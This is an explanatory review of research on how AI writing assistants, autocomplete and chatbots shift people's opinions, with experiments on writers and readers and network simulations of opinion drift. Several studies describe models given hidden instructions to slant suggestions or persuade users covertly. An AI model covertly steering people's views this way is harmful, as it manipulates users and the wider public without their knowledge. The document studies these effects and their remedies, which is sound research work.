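The most effective method Röttger and colleagues tried was to generate ten paragraphs for each request and return the one whose predicted extremity best matched that of the writer's own paragraph. They trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the writer's bullet points, how extreme readers would find the writer's own. The tool penalized candidates more for being too extreme than for being too moderate. The predictions were typically off by six to nine points, often more than the shift they were meant to correct, but the method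 still cut the average extremity distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

With this method, the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The method also removed about a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity that writers generally welcomed. A company that adopted it would give its customers a less appealing product to solve a problem that few of them notice.

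The fall in preference would help reduce the shift across the whole population if writers who rejected the AI version used their own words. If people publish the AI paragraph only when they prefer it, and those paragraphs have the average distortion, the average published text shifts by 0.589 × 7.4, or 4.4 points, without the method and by 0.488 × 3.4, or 1.7 points, with it. If the writers who no longer preferred the AI version switched to a competitor's unmodified tool instead, the shift with the method would be 2.4 points.

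A simpler approach is to have the tool change less of the text. Chen and Chen found that for every 10% of a message that a model rewrote, software lost about 9.7% of its ability to judge hostility. Requests to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation led to changes in just 3–6% of the words. Asking for the writer's exact tone worked with one model but not another, and the model it worked with had changed almost nothing. Tools that only proofread should therefore do less damage, but asking for grammar corrections doesn't guarantee less damage, as the student's essay about self-driving cars shows.

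In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to suggest small edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. The training rewarded edits that stayed close to the original meaning and made the argument more appropriate. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as full rewrites. Small edits make a change of meaning easier to spot, but writers still have to check for it, and the British writers left 77% of their AI paragraphs unchanged.

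## Experiments on people who write with AI tools or read the result

People can publish an AI tool's slanted wording without coming to believe it, so to find out whether the tool also changes their minds, researchers have to ask what they think after using it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these experiments in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They showed 1,506 people in the United States a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and asked them to write a reply of at least five sentences. A third of the participants wrote without AI help. The rest had an autocomplete based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions toward the view that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other.

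Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the autocomplete had shifted the posts by about 0.29 in the direction of its bias, or half a standard deviation. The writers' own opinions shifted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose autocomplete favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

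Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Posts written in less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those that took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But convenience can't explain the whole shift, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the tool. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the tool contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

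Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made people feel committed to it. These recalled opinions had also shifted by 0.14 SD. Some people seem to have misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, which would make this kind of influence hard for them to notice.

### Autocomplete on political issues

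Several of the same researchers later tested more contested topics in two experiments with 2,582 participants. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance. Naaman was drawing on this work in his remark about 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

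In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, one had an autocomplete that favoured testing, and one read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as far as Velez's openly persuasive chatbot moved people on universal basic income.

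The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the fixed list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that some of the influence comes from people putting the biased views into their own writing. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These people may have borrowed the ideas and put them in their own words. A suggestion also appears just when a writer is looking for something to say, so people may absorb it more thoroughly than a list they read beforehand.

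The 1,097 participants in the second experiment gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the autocomplete continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who had AI help again moved towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

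The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither approach reduced the shift. Those told afterwards didn't return to their earlier view even after learning that the tool had been steering them.

### From a deliberate slant to an accidental one

Both teams introduced the bias deliberately. Jakesch and colleagues made it much stronger than it usually is in ordinary tools, because they wanted to see what such a tool could do. Of the complete sentences their tool suggested, 86% argued for the intended side.

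In the social media experiment, posts moved by 0.29 on a two-unit scale, or about 14.5 points out of 100, and held opinions moved by 0.2 SD. If held opinions always moved in proportion to the text, a tool that shifted posts by three points would move its users' held opinions by about 0.04 SD. An experiment would need more than 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Nobody has established that the relationship is proportional. A slight slant might have no effect at all, or it might have more effect than its size suggests, because people are even less likely to notice it.

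Autocomplete also makes suggestions while writers are still deciding what to say, whereas someone who presses "Improve my post" has already written down a view. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. That seems sensible, but these experiments tested only autocomplete, so they don't show how much writing first protects people from being swayed.

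### What AI-assisted text does to readers

A post has one writer and may have thousands of readers, so even a much smaller effect on each reader could matter more than the effect on the writer. In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested the effect on readers with paragraphs from their main study. They paired each writer's own paragraph with one that AI had produced from the same writer's bullet points. They dropped the pairs in which the writer preferred their own version, then chose the 200 in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

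In the persuasion study, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with each of five propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about it. For one of the five, they read an irrelevant text instead. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's side than the human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had distorted impressions most, and there was no detectable difference where it had distorted them least.

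The researchers couldn't assign distortion at random, so their results don't show that distortion itself makes a text persuasive. They measured distortion as the average change across 20 traits, and the largest change in their main study was in how informative a paragraph seemed (23.4 points), not how extreme. AI also changed impressions more when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The 2.87 points may therefore largely reflect the difference between a good argument and a poor one. The study also used only the most and least distorted pairs, so the effect of a typical AI-assisted paragraph may not be 1.41 points.

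The extra persuasion works for both sides, so it partly cancels out, as extremity distortion does. If 60% of the paragraphs people read are in favour, the net effect is only about 0.3 points. It would be larger if supporters used AI more than opponents did, or if the tool also had a directional bias.

Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more. In a second study, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph and decided how much of it to give to the writer. They were told that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The gap was 2.49p for the most distorted pairs and 0.58p for the least distorted. This trust could affect drift because, in the dot experiments, the long-run bias depended more on how much people listened to one another than on how biased each person was.

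Nobody in the persuasion study read more than one paragraph about the same proposition, so the study can't show whether a second enthusiastic paragraph adds to the effect of the first. Accumulation depends on whether it does.

### Learning a bias through repetition

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) exposed people to the same bias hundreds of times. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

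The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because the answers were unreliable. People were right only 63% of the time, so a program that couldn't predict individual answers well could still gain accuracy by favouring the more common one. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with a 3-point bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

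Next, a new group of 50 people judged 300 sets of faces in six blocks. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers tracked bias in the first answers, so a rise couldn't come from people copying the program's answer to the same set. Three other groups saw answers from a different source or under a false label.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
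|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the more biased answers and the AI label contributed to the effect. The label had a particularly strong influence on whether people changed their answers, which they did in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person. An AI-edited post usually appears under a human name, so its readers are most like the group that believed the AI's answers came from a person. In that group, the bias rose by less than half as much.

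Glickman and Sharot report a steady rise over the six blocks with no levelling off, but it was probably close to a limit. If people learn to match their partner, the shift stops at the partner's bias. The program chose "more sad" 65% of the time, and by the last block the people paired with it had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to that figure. The people who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6%, almost the same as the 54.8% among those who had supplied the answers.

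The limit is less clear in another experiment. Fifty people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, alongside an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points. Their estimates shifted by an average of five points, and the shift was still growing by about a point in each of the five blocks. At that rate, they would have needed many more blocks to reach the algorithm's level, and they might never have reached it.

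Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of the feedback loop in their title. They didn't train a second program on the answers of the people whom the first one had influenced, so the growth in bias they measured came from one fixed program. They found no amplification between people, which seems to conflict with Hardy's networks, where a shared bias nearly doubled. Differences in design may explain this. Hardy's participants had a cash bonus that renewed the bias in every wave, and they saw eight votes at a time, while Glickman and Sharot's participants had only a slight bias, which practice removed, and saw one answer at a time.

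Repeated exposure to an algorithm can also make people more accurate. When another 50 people worked with an algorithm that was always right, their own estimates of the dots improved by 3.6 points on average and were still improving at the end. People who learn from a tool will therefore pick up whatever patterns its answers contain.

A later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), suggests that what people learn can be quite narrow. In the study, 175 students diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. For the first 60 samples, they saw advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and right about the rest. The students then judged 25 more samples without the advice.

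Students who had no information about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the 40%-dark samples while they had its incorrect advice and 19% after the advice stopped. They misjudged 5% and then 3% of the 60%-dark samples, which were just as lopsided but came with correct advice. So some of the bias continued without the AI, at least for a few minutes. But on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the students' answers matched the direction of the AI's errors only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. By analogy, a tool that moved people's opinions on nuclear energy might have little effect on their views about climate policy in general.

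### How long a shift lasts

None of these autocomplete or reading experiments checked people's opinions weeks later. The best evidence on how long changes in opinion last comes from conversations with AI. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about either a political issue, such as housing, immigration or economic policy, or a non-political topic. In the political conversations, the researchers told the model to either strengthen or weaken the participant's view. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the model could strengthen a view.

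People can become less confident in a position without changing it, but they might then give more weight to the next thing they read. In the network models, that would mean less stubbornness, so the same bias would have a larger long-run effect.

An effect that is still detectable after three weeks might have lost a tenth of its size or nine-tenths, and the long-run total from repeated exposure depends heavily on which. The table calculates that total from the share left after 21 days, using the earlier recursion, in which the same fraction of a shift fades each day. The last two columns give the total as a multiple of the push from one exposure.

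| Left after 21 days | Fades per day | Total with daily exposure | Total with weekly exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 200 times | 29 times |
| 50% | 3.2% | 31 times | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9.6 times | 1.9 times |

With a push of 0.1 points a day, the long-run shift could be from 1 to 20 points. Reaching 90% of the 20-point shift would take about 15 months, and would require the four-hundredth exposure to have as much effect as the first. The shift also may not fade at a constant rate. If most of it disappears within a day and a small remainder lasts for months, only the remainder accumulates, and a survey taken straight after the task would greatly overstate the lasting effect.

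### When people are wary

Warnings failed against slanted autocomplete, but they have worked better against chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that usually argued against their view. The first experiment covered housing policy, and the second covered 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively.

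Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so it is safer to say that the warnings reduced the change by between a quarter and a half. Telling people which side the model would argue for gave no detectable extra protection, and the warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

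DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more partisan message. They had ChatGPT argue for the economists' view with 2,144 Americans who held beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that the model was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message, which included a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party, reduced the change in belief by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%.

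Transcripts from that experiment suggest that wariness makes people argue back rather than lose interest, since those who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more. That may help explain why warnings did so little for autocomplete users, who saw suggested next words for their own essays instead of a chatbot's case they could dispute. The warning's wording may matter too, because Science News compares the warning in the autocomplete study to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need to see a warning alongside each biased suggestion.

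Teaching people how language models work is another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word and learning which answers earned rewards. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended particular hotels. The game reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%, but the 95% interval runs from 4% to 65%. The study measured payments and hotel choices, which may not respond in the same way as political opinions.

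Specific information about the AI's errors helped the students judge the tissue samples. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the samples on which it gave bad advice. The figure was 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read nothing about the AI's accuracy. But in another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who used the AI after reading a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

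When an AI is right, wariness can keep people from correcting their mistakes. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting misconceptions, so people who resisted it were more likely to stay wrong. The researchers' message also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

Even an effective warning would only reduce drift. In the recursion, a warning that halves every push also halves the long-run shift. This assumes the warning stays equally effective over time, but these experiments tested warnings only once, on people who had just read them.

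## Simulations of AI-edited opinions in a social network

The experiments on writers and readers tested people one at a time. On a social network, readers also write, so someone who has moved slightly towards a tool's side will then use the same tool to edit a slightly different opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated this loop, and their result is the main support for the claim that a network can amplify a tool's bias. The University of Oxford announced in *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) that the simulations showed how minor changes "could gradually shift opinion across online communities". The simulations do show that this could happen, but any conclusion about whether it would happen depends on a 1990 model of social influence and on several numbers that the researchers had to choose.

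### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen built on an older model by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of their neighbours' opinions. (A neighbour here is anyone whose posts a person reads.) Friedkin and Johnsen added an attachment to the opinion each person started with:

new opinion = *L* × original opinion + (1 − *L*) × average of neighbours' expressed opinions

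*L* is the person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. For example, a person with a stubbornness of 0.3 starts at 0.4, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and their neighbours average 0.6. Their new opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.54. If the neighbours stay at 0.6, the person stays at 0.54 in every later round, because each update uses the original 0.4 rather than the latest opinion. The average can give some neighbours more weight than others.

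One explanation for this attachment, from *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), is that past influences still affect people.

### A tool between the writer and the reader

In the version by Tsirtsis and colleagues, neighbours see the tool's edit of a post instead of the writer's actual opinion. For the mathematical analysis, the researchers assumed a simple tool that turns an opinion *x* into:

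*f*(*x*) = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *v*

Here *v* is the opinion that the tool leaves unchanged, and *m* is the weight the edited post gives the writer's opinion. If *m* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.7, the tool turns an opinion of 0.4 into 0.43 and one of 0.9 into 0.88. In a population whose average opinion is 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.03, or three points out of 100.

Together, the two formulas imply that a person with a stubbornness of 0.3 forms a new opinion by giving a weight of 30% to their original opinion, 63% to their neighbours' actual opinions, and 7% to *v*. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone on the network.

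The neighbours' 63% makes no difference to the final average, because their opinions are mixtures of the same two ingredients. The population ends up at a compromise between its original average and *v*, weighted 30 to 7:

(0.30 × 0.4 + 0.07 × 0.7) / 0.37 = 0.457

That is a shift of 0.057, almost twice the one-off bias. The general formula applies when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, so that nobody's opinion carries more total weight in the network than anyone else's:

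amplification factor = (1 − *L*) / (*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *m*))

The table applies it to the same tool and the same starting average of 0.4.

| Stubbornness | Weight on *v* | Amplification factor | Long-run shift | Long-run average | Rounds to reach 90% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.027 | 0.427 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 1.9 | 0.057 | 0.457 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 4.7 | 0.142 | 0.542 | 11 |
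| 0 (limit) | 10% | 10 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 22 |

When stubbornness is 0.5, the network slightly reduces the bias. Roughly, a weak tool's bias grows only if people give their neighbours' opinions more weight than their own original opinion.

The average can never pass *v*, because it is a mixture of *v* and the original average. Even people with no stubbornness would stop at 0.7. The direction of the shift also depends on the population's starting average, so the tool that raises an average of 0.4 would lower an average of 0.9.

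The shift follows the push-and-return recursion. With a stubbornness of 0.3, it is 0.021 after one round, then 0.034, 0.043, 0.048 and 0.051, which is over 90% of its final size. The model therefore predicts that the bias will be amplified but that the shift will level off. If people stopped using the tool, the shift would shrink by 30% each round, leaving about a sixth of it after five rounds.

### The simulation on Twitter

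Real tools don't follow such a simple formula, and influence on real networks is not balanced. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also simulated opinions on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts and 1.7 million follower links. They modelled the tool by fitting curves to their measurements of how Gemma 3 12B edits posts on each topic, but they made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. Users who leaned in favour started at around 0.75 and those who leaned against at around 0.25, and stubbornness varied slightly around a chosen average. A fixed share of users, usually 60%, ran every post through the tool for 100 rounds.

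In one set of simulations, 40% of users started out in favour of abortion and the average stubbornness was 0.3. When nobody used the tool, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. The more people used the tool, the higher the average rose, and it levelled off in every case. Shifts were generally larger on topics where Gemma had a larger bias. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

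The researchers then varied stubbornness and the share of users who started in favour. The shift grew as users became less stubborn. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side. At its highest, the shift was about nine times the one-off bias.

A factor of nine is hard to get from the formula. Even for an extremely weak tool, the factor can't exceed (1 − *L*)/*L*, which is 2.3 when stubbornness (*L*) is 0.3 and reaches nine only when it falls to 0.1. So either the simulated users gave their original opinions very little weight, or the figure reflects something the formula leaves out.

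The formula leaves out tools that push opinions apart, because it requires *m* to be less than 1, which means editing brings any two opinions closer together. If Gemma's fitted curves had done that everywhere, each user's opinion should have settled. But on the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some users' opinions kept changing when stubbornness was low, even though the average settled. Parts of the curves are therefore almost certainly steep enough to turn a small difference between two drafts into a larger one between the edited posts.

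A steeper curve can greatly increase the amplification. If a tool turns a gap of 0.10 between two drafts into a gap of 0.13, *m* is 1.3, and the same formula gives a factor of 7.8 at a stubbornness of 0.3. This applies only while opinions stay in the steep part of the curve. A steeper curve could also explain why the shift was largest in evenly divided populations, since a small push can move the average opinion past the middle, and the tool then pushes it further in the same direction.

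The ratio could also be high because the one-off bias is close to zero. That can't happen with the simple tool, because its one-off bias and long-run shift shrink together. It can happen with a curved tool, because the one-off bias depends on how the tool treats users' original opinions, near 0.25 and 0.75, while the long-run shift depends on how it treats their later opinions. In a well-mixed population with a stubbornness of 0.3 and 40% in favour, discussion alone brings the two groups' opinions to about 0.39 and 0.54.

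Suppose, in an invented example, that 40% of posts are at 0.75 and 60% are at 0.25. A tool raises posts at 0.75 by 0.06, lowers posts at 0.25 by 0.04 and raises posts near the middle by 0.03. The one-off bias is 0.4 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.04, which is zero, yet the average will still rise once opinions have moved towards the middle. The amplification factor would be infinite even if the shift were small. A factor of nine therefore doesn't show that the shift is large, since it would mean a shift of 2.7 points if the one-off bias were 0.3 points and 27 points if the bias were three points.

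A simulation using GPT-5.6 Luna, which reversed the stance of far fewer abortion posts than Gemma did, would probably have produced a smaller shift.

### How stubborn people are

Tsirtsis and colleagues had good reasons to choose the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which is simple enough to analyse and has been tested on people. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's point that no other model of this kind has gone through a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. Tsirtsis and colleagues list earlier tests, including studies of book clubs and of the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

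But *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes the model as validated for small and medium-sized groups. In a group such as a book club, members know each other and discuss the same question until they are done. People scrolling through posts from hundreds of accounts may respond differently, and the earlier tests can't be used to estimate *L* for them.

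Without such a measurement, researchers choose their own values for stubbornness. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) illustrates the model with values drawn at random between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A stubbornness of 0.5 would be enough to remove the amplification for the tool in the table. In experiments on advice, people typically move 30% to 50% of the way towards someone else's view, which would suggest a stubbornness of 0.5 to 0.7 and an amplification factor of 0.91 to 0.41.

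Advice experiments are an imperfect guide, though, because they usually measure a single exchange on a question of fact. The model also has no set length for a round. If a round is one post, people probably move much less than 30% of the way towards it. If a round is a year of reading, they might move further, but the five rounds needed for most of the shift would then take five years.

Stubbornness may also change during a discussion, and Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a variant that allows for this. In the variant, people become less stubborn as their neighbours' posts move further from their original opinion:

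stubbornness = maximum − *s* × distance between original opinion and neighbours' posts

People also become less likely to use the tool as their opinion moves away from the middle. The maximum stubbornness averaged 0.3, and the highest probability of using the tool was 60%.

Surprisingly, the average ended up further in the direction of the tool's bias when strongly opinionated people used the tool less, possibly because the tool then had fewer chances to make strong opponents' posts even stronger. The average also moved further in that direction when *s* was smaller, meaning people were more stubborn, whereas the basic model predicts the opposite.

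The second result is hard to interpret because the researchers reported the final average, not the difference from a population without the tool. Changing *s* alone moves the average. Suppose 40% of people start at 0.75 and 60% at 0.25, and everyone reads posts from the whole population. The minority starts further from the average, so its members lose more of their stubbornness. With *s* at 0.5, the average would fall from 0.45 to about 0.36 even if nobody used AI.

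The variant also assumes that disagreement makes people more open. It could just as easily make them dig in or stop reading.

### Expressed opinions, outside news and unedited posts

The model uses a text's score as the writer's opinion. An edited post can score higher just because its wording is clearer, so some of the bias put into the simulation may reflect changes that readers would hardly notice.

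It is also unclear whether the model changes people's private opinions or only the ones they express. The *Opinion Dynamics* survey treats the original opinion as private and fixed, and the changing one as the *expressed* opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues treat the changing value as the opinion a user actually has before the tool edits it. If the survey's reading is right, the simulation predicts what people would say among their neighbours, not what they would tell a pollster in private, and it could show a large shift even if no one's private opinion changed.

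Readers in the simulation never discount what they see. If they knew about the tool and corrected for half of its effect, the effective value of *m* would rise from 0.9 to 0.95. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift would fall from 5.7 points to 3.1.

Nothing outside the network affects the simulated users after the start, either. Suppose people gave 30% of the weight to their original opinion, 20% to news that stayed at the population's starting average, and 50% to their neighbours. The result would be the same as with a stubbornness of 0.5, and the amplification would disappear. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the fixed part of each person's opinion can represent the media, though this protects people only if the media don't share the tool's bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues say future work should include factors such as traditional media and outside events.

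Another assumption is that everyone who adopts the tool uses it for every post. The next table shows results for different shares of posts passing through the tool, with the simple tool from before and a stubbornness of 0.3. The rates for Medium and Reddit are the estimates of AI-assisted posts that Chen and Chen cited.

| Share of posts edited | Long-run shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 |
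| 60% (the main simulations) | 3.7 |
| 38% (Medium and Quora) | 2.4 |
| 3% (upper estimate for Reddit) | 0.2 |

On a platform like Reddit, the shift would be far too small for a survey to detect. The simulation picked the tool's users at random, so edited posts were spread evenly. If heavily followed accounts used the tool more than others did, the shift would be larger.

Some of the model's simplifications probably make the simulated shift too small. In the autocomplete experiments, writers' own opinions moved towards the tool's side, but in the simulation the tool changes only what other people see. The model also gives ten neighbours who all post at 0.8 the same influence as one. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) mentions research from 2025 in which people's opinions shifted more when they interacted with several AI agents instead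 of one. Many similar posts may likewise persuade people more than a single post.

### AI as a participant

Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, simulated a chatbot with its own opinion rather than an editing tool. Most of their simulations had 100 people with random opinions from −1 to 1. Some people ignored the chatbot, some averaged its opinion with their neighbours', and some adopted it outright. The first two groups listened only to opinions within a certain distance of their own, so a moderate might ignore an extreme chatbot. To anyone who listened, the chatbot counted as much as a person connected to everybody in the network.

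The average opinion moved in the direction the chatbot leaned. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of AI users and the change in average opinion, but their design would have hidden one. They ran the same combinations of users with chatbot opinions from −1 to 1, so extra AI users would have lowered the average in some runs and raised it by the same amount in others.

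The result depends heavily on how stubbornness is defined. In Li's model, people hold on to their current opinion rather than their original one, so stubbornness slows their shift but doesn't stop it. For example, someone might start at 40 out of 100, have a stubbornness of 0.5, and listen only to a source fixed at 70. If they are attached to their current opinion, they move to 55, then 62.5, then 66.3, and eventually reach 70. If they are attached to their original opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they move to 55 and stay there.

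How people use the AI also affects how much they disagree. When everyone simply adopted the chatbot's opinion, the spread of opinions was zero by definition. When everyone combined it with their neighbours' views, the average standard deviation was 0.370, compared with 0.267 when nobody used the chatbot. Li and colleagues present this as 38.6% more diversity of opinion. The increase is probably due to the rule about distance, which lets a chatbot at one end of the scale pull nearby people towards it while everyone else ignores it. An editing tool wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because its output starts from each writer's own draft.

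### Language models in place of people

Some researchers replace the formulas with language models that read each other's arguments and then keep or change their stated opinions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 copies of Llama 3.2 discuss four topics for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Up to ten copies always stayed at 2, while the others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one step per round. Each round, every copy received the positions and reasons of all the others.

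Berjawi and colleagues compared these discussions to a Friedkin-Johnsen model with a stubbornness of 0.5 and concluded that language-based interaction amplifies the influence of a minority. The table gives the average shift among the agents that could change their opinions. It also includes a calculation for simple averaging, in which each agent adopts the average of the others' opinions and gives no weight to its original one.

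| Agents fixed at 2 | Friedkin-Johnsen | Simple averaging (calculated) | Llama, AI regulation | Llama, other three topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.61 to 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.05 to 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.51 to 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.62 to 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 to 1.92 |

Simple averaging, which involves no language, produces shifts much closer to Llama's than the Friedkin-Johnsen model does. This is probably because the prompt gave each Llama agent its previous opinion but not its original one, so nothing kept it near its starting point. Much of the apparent amplification may therefore come from the agents' lack of attachment to their original opinions. However, Llama's agents made most of their changes in the first three rounds, whereas averaging would have shifted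 opinions more gradually.

In the first row, where no agent had a fixed opinion, the agents still moved by the equivalent of 16 to 20 points out of 100 on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change. Llama already leaned towards agreeing with all three propositions. The fixed agents always argued for agreement too, so the experiment can't show how far they would have moved the others against that leaning.

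Berjawi and colleagues also found that the agents' reasons came to resemble those of the biased minority even when their stated positions moved only moderately. Someone who read only the text would overestimate how much the agents agreed. If people behave the same way, researchers who measure opinion drift from posts would overestimate the drift.

A model's existing views can influence these simulations in other ways. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that agents tended to produce accurate information and converge on the scientific consensus. This makes them poor substitutes for a population in which some people reject the consensus for decades.

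Researchers can also use prompts to make simulated users more stubborn. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), the prompts give each user's opinion as a percentage and take its stubbornness into account. The researchers checked that a group of extremely positive users didn't quickly become neutral or negative, but they warn that small changes to a prompt may affect the results. With this method, researchers still set stubbornness as a number, but the language model may not follow it consistently.

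Studies also disagree on whether the simpler formulas describe groups of language models. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which DeGroot's model or the Friedkin-Johnsen model fits small groups well. It also cites one in which opinions change more sharply than the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts, and another in which the agents never reach the consensus that DeGroot's model predicts.

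A formula can fit the behaviour of a group of language models perfectly even if neither behaves like people. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports an audit of 576 simulations with language models. Of the 57 on opinion dynamics and attitude change, only 38% of those that could be assessed used data from real people, rather than a theoretical model, as their reference. Across the whole audit, six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment from its instructions 65% of the time. A model that recognises an experiment on polarisation may produce polarisation because textbooks describe that result.

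When language models stand in for the public in a simulation, they may already lean the same way as the AI text tool being studied. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would need to run the same discussion without it and subtract any drift that occurs anyway. In Berjawi's discussions of immigration, that would mean subtracting 0.78 points from the 1.91-point shift seen with ten biased agents.

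## Studies of AI models trained on AI-influenced text

In those simulations, the same AI text tool edited posts for 100 rounds without changing. Real companies keep replacing their models and train the new ones partly on web text that older models helped write. A post that one model made more enthusiastic about AI in schools can become training text for the next model, which edits a new round of posts. A small directional bias might grow this way from one generation of models to the next, even if no reader changed their mind.

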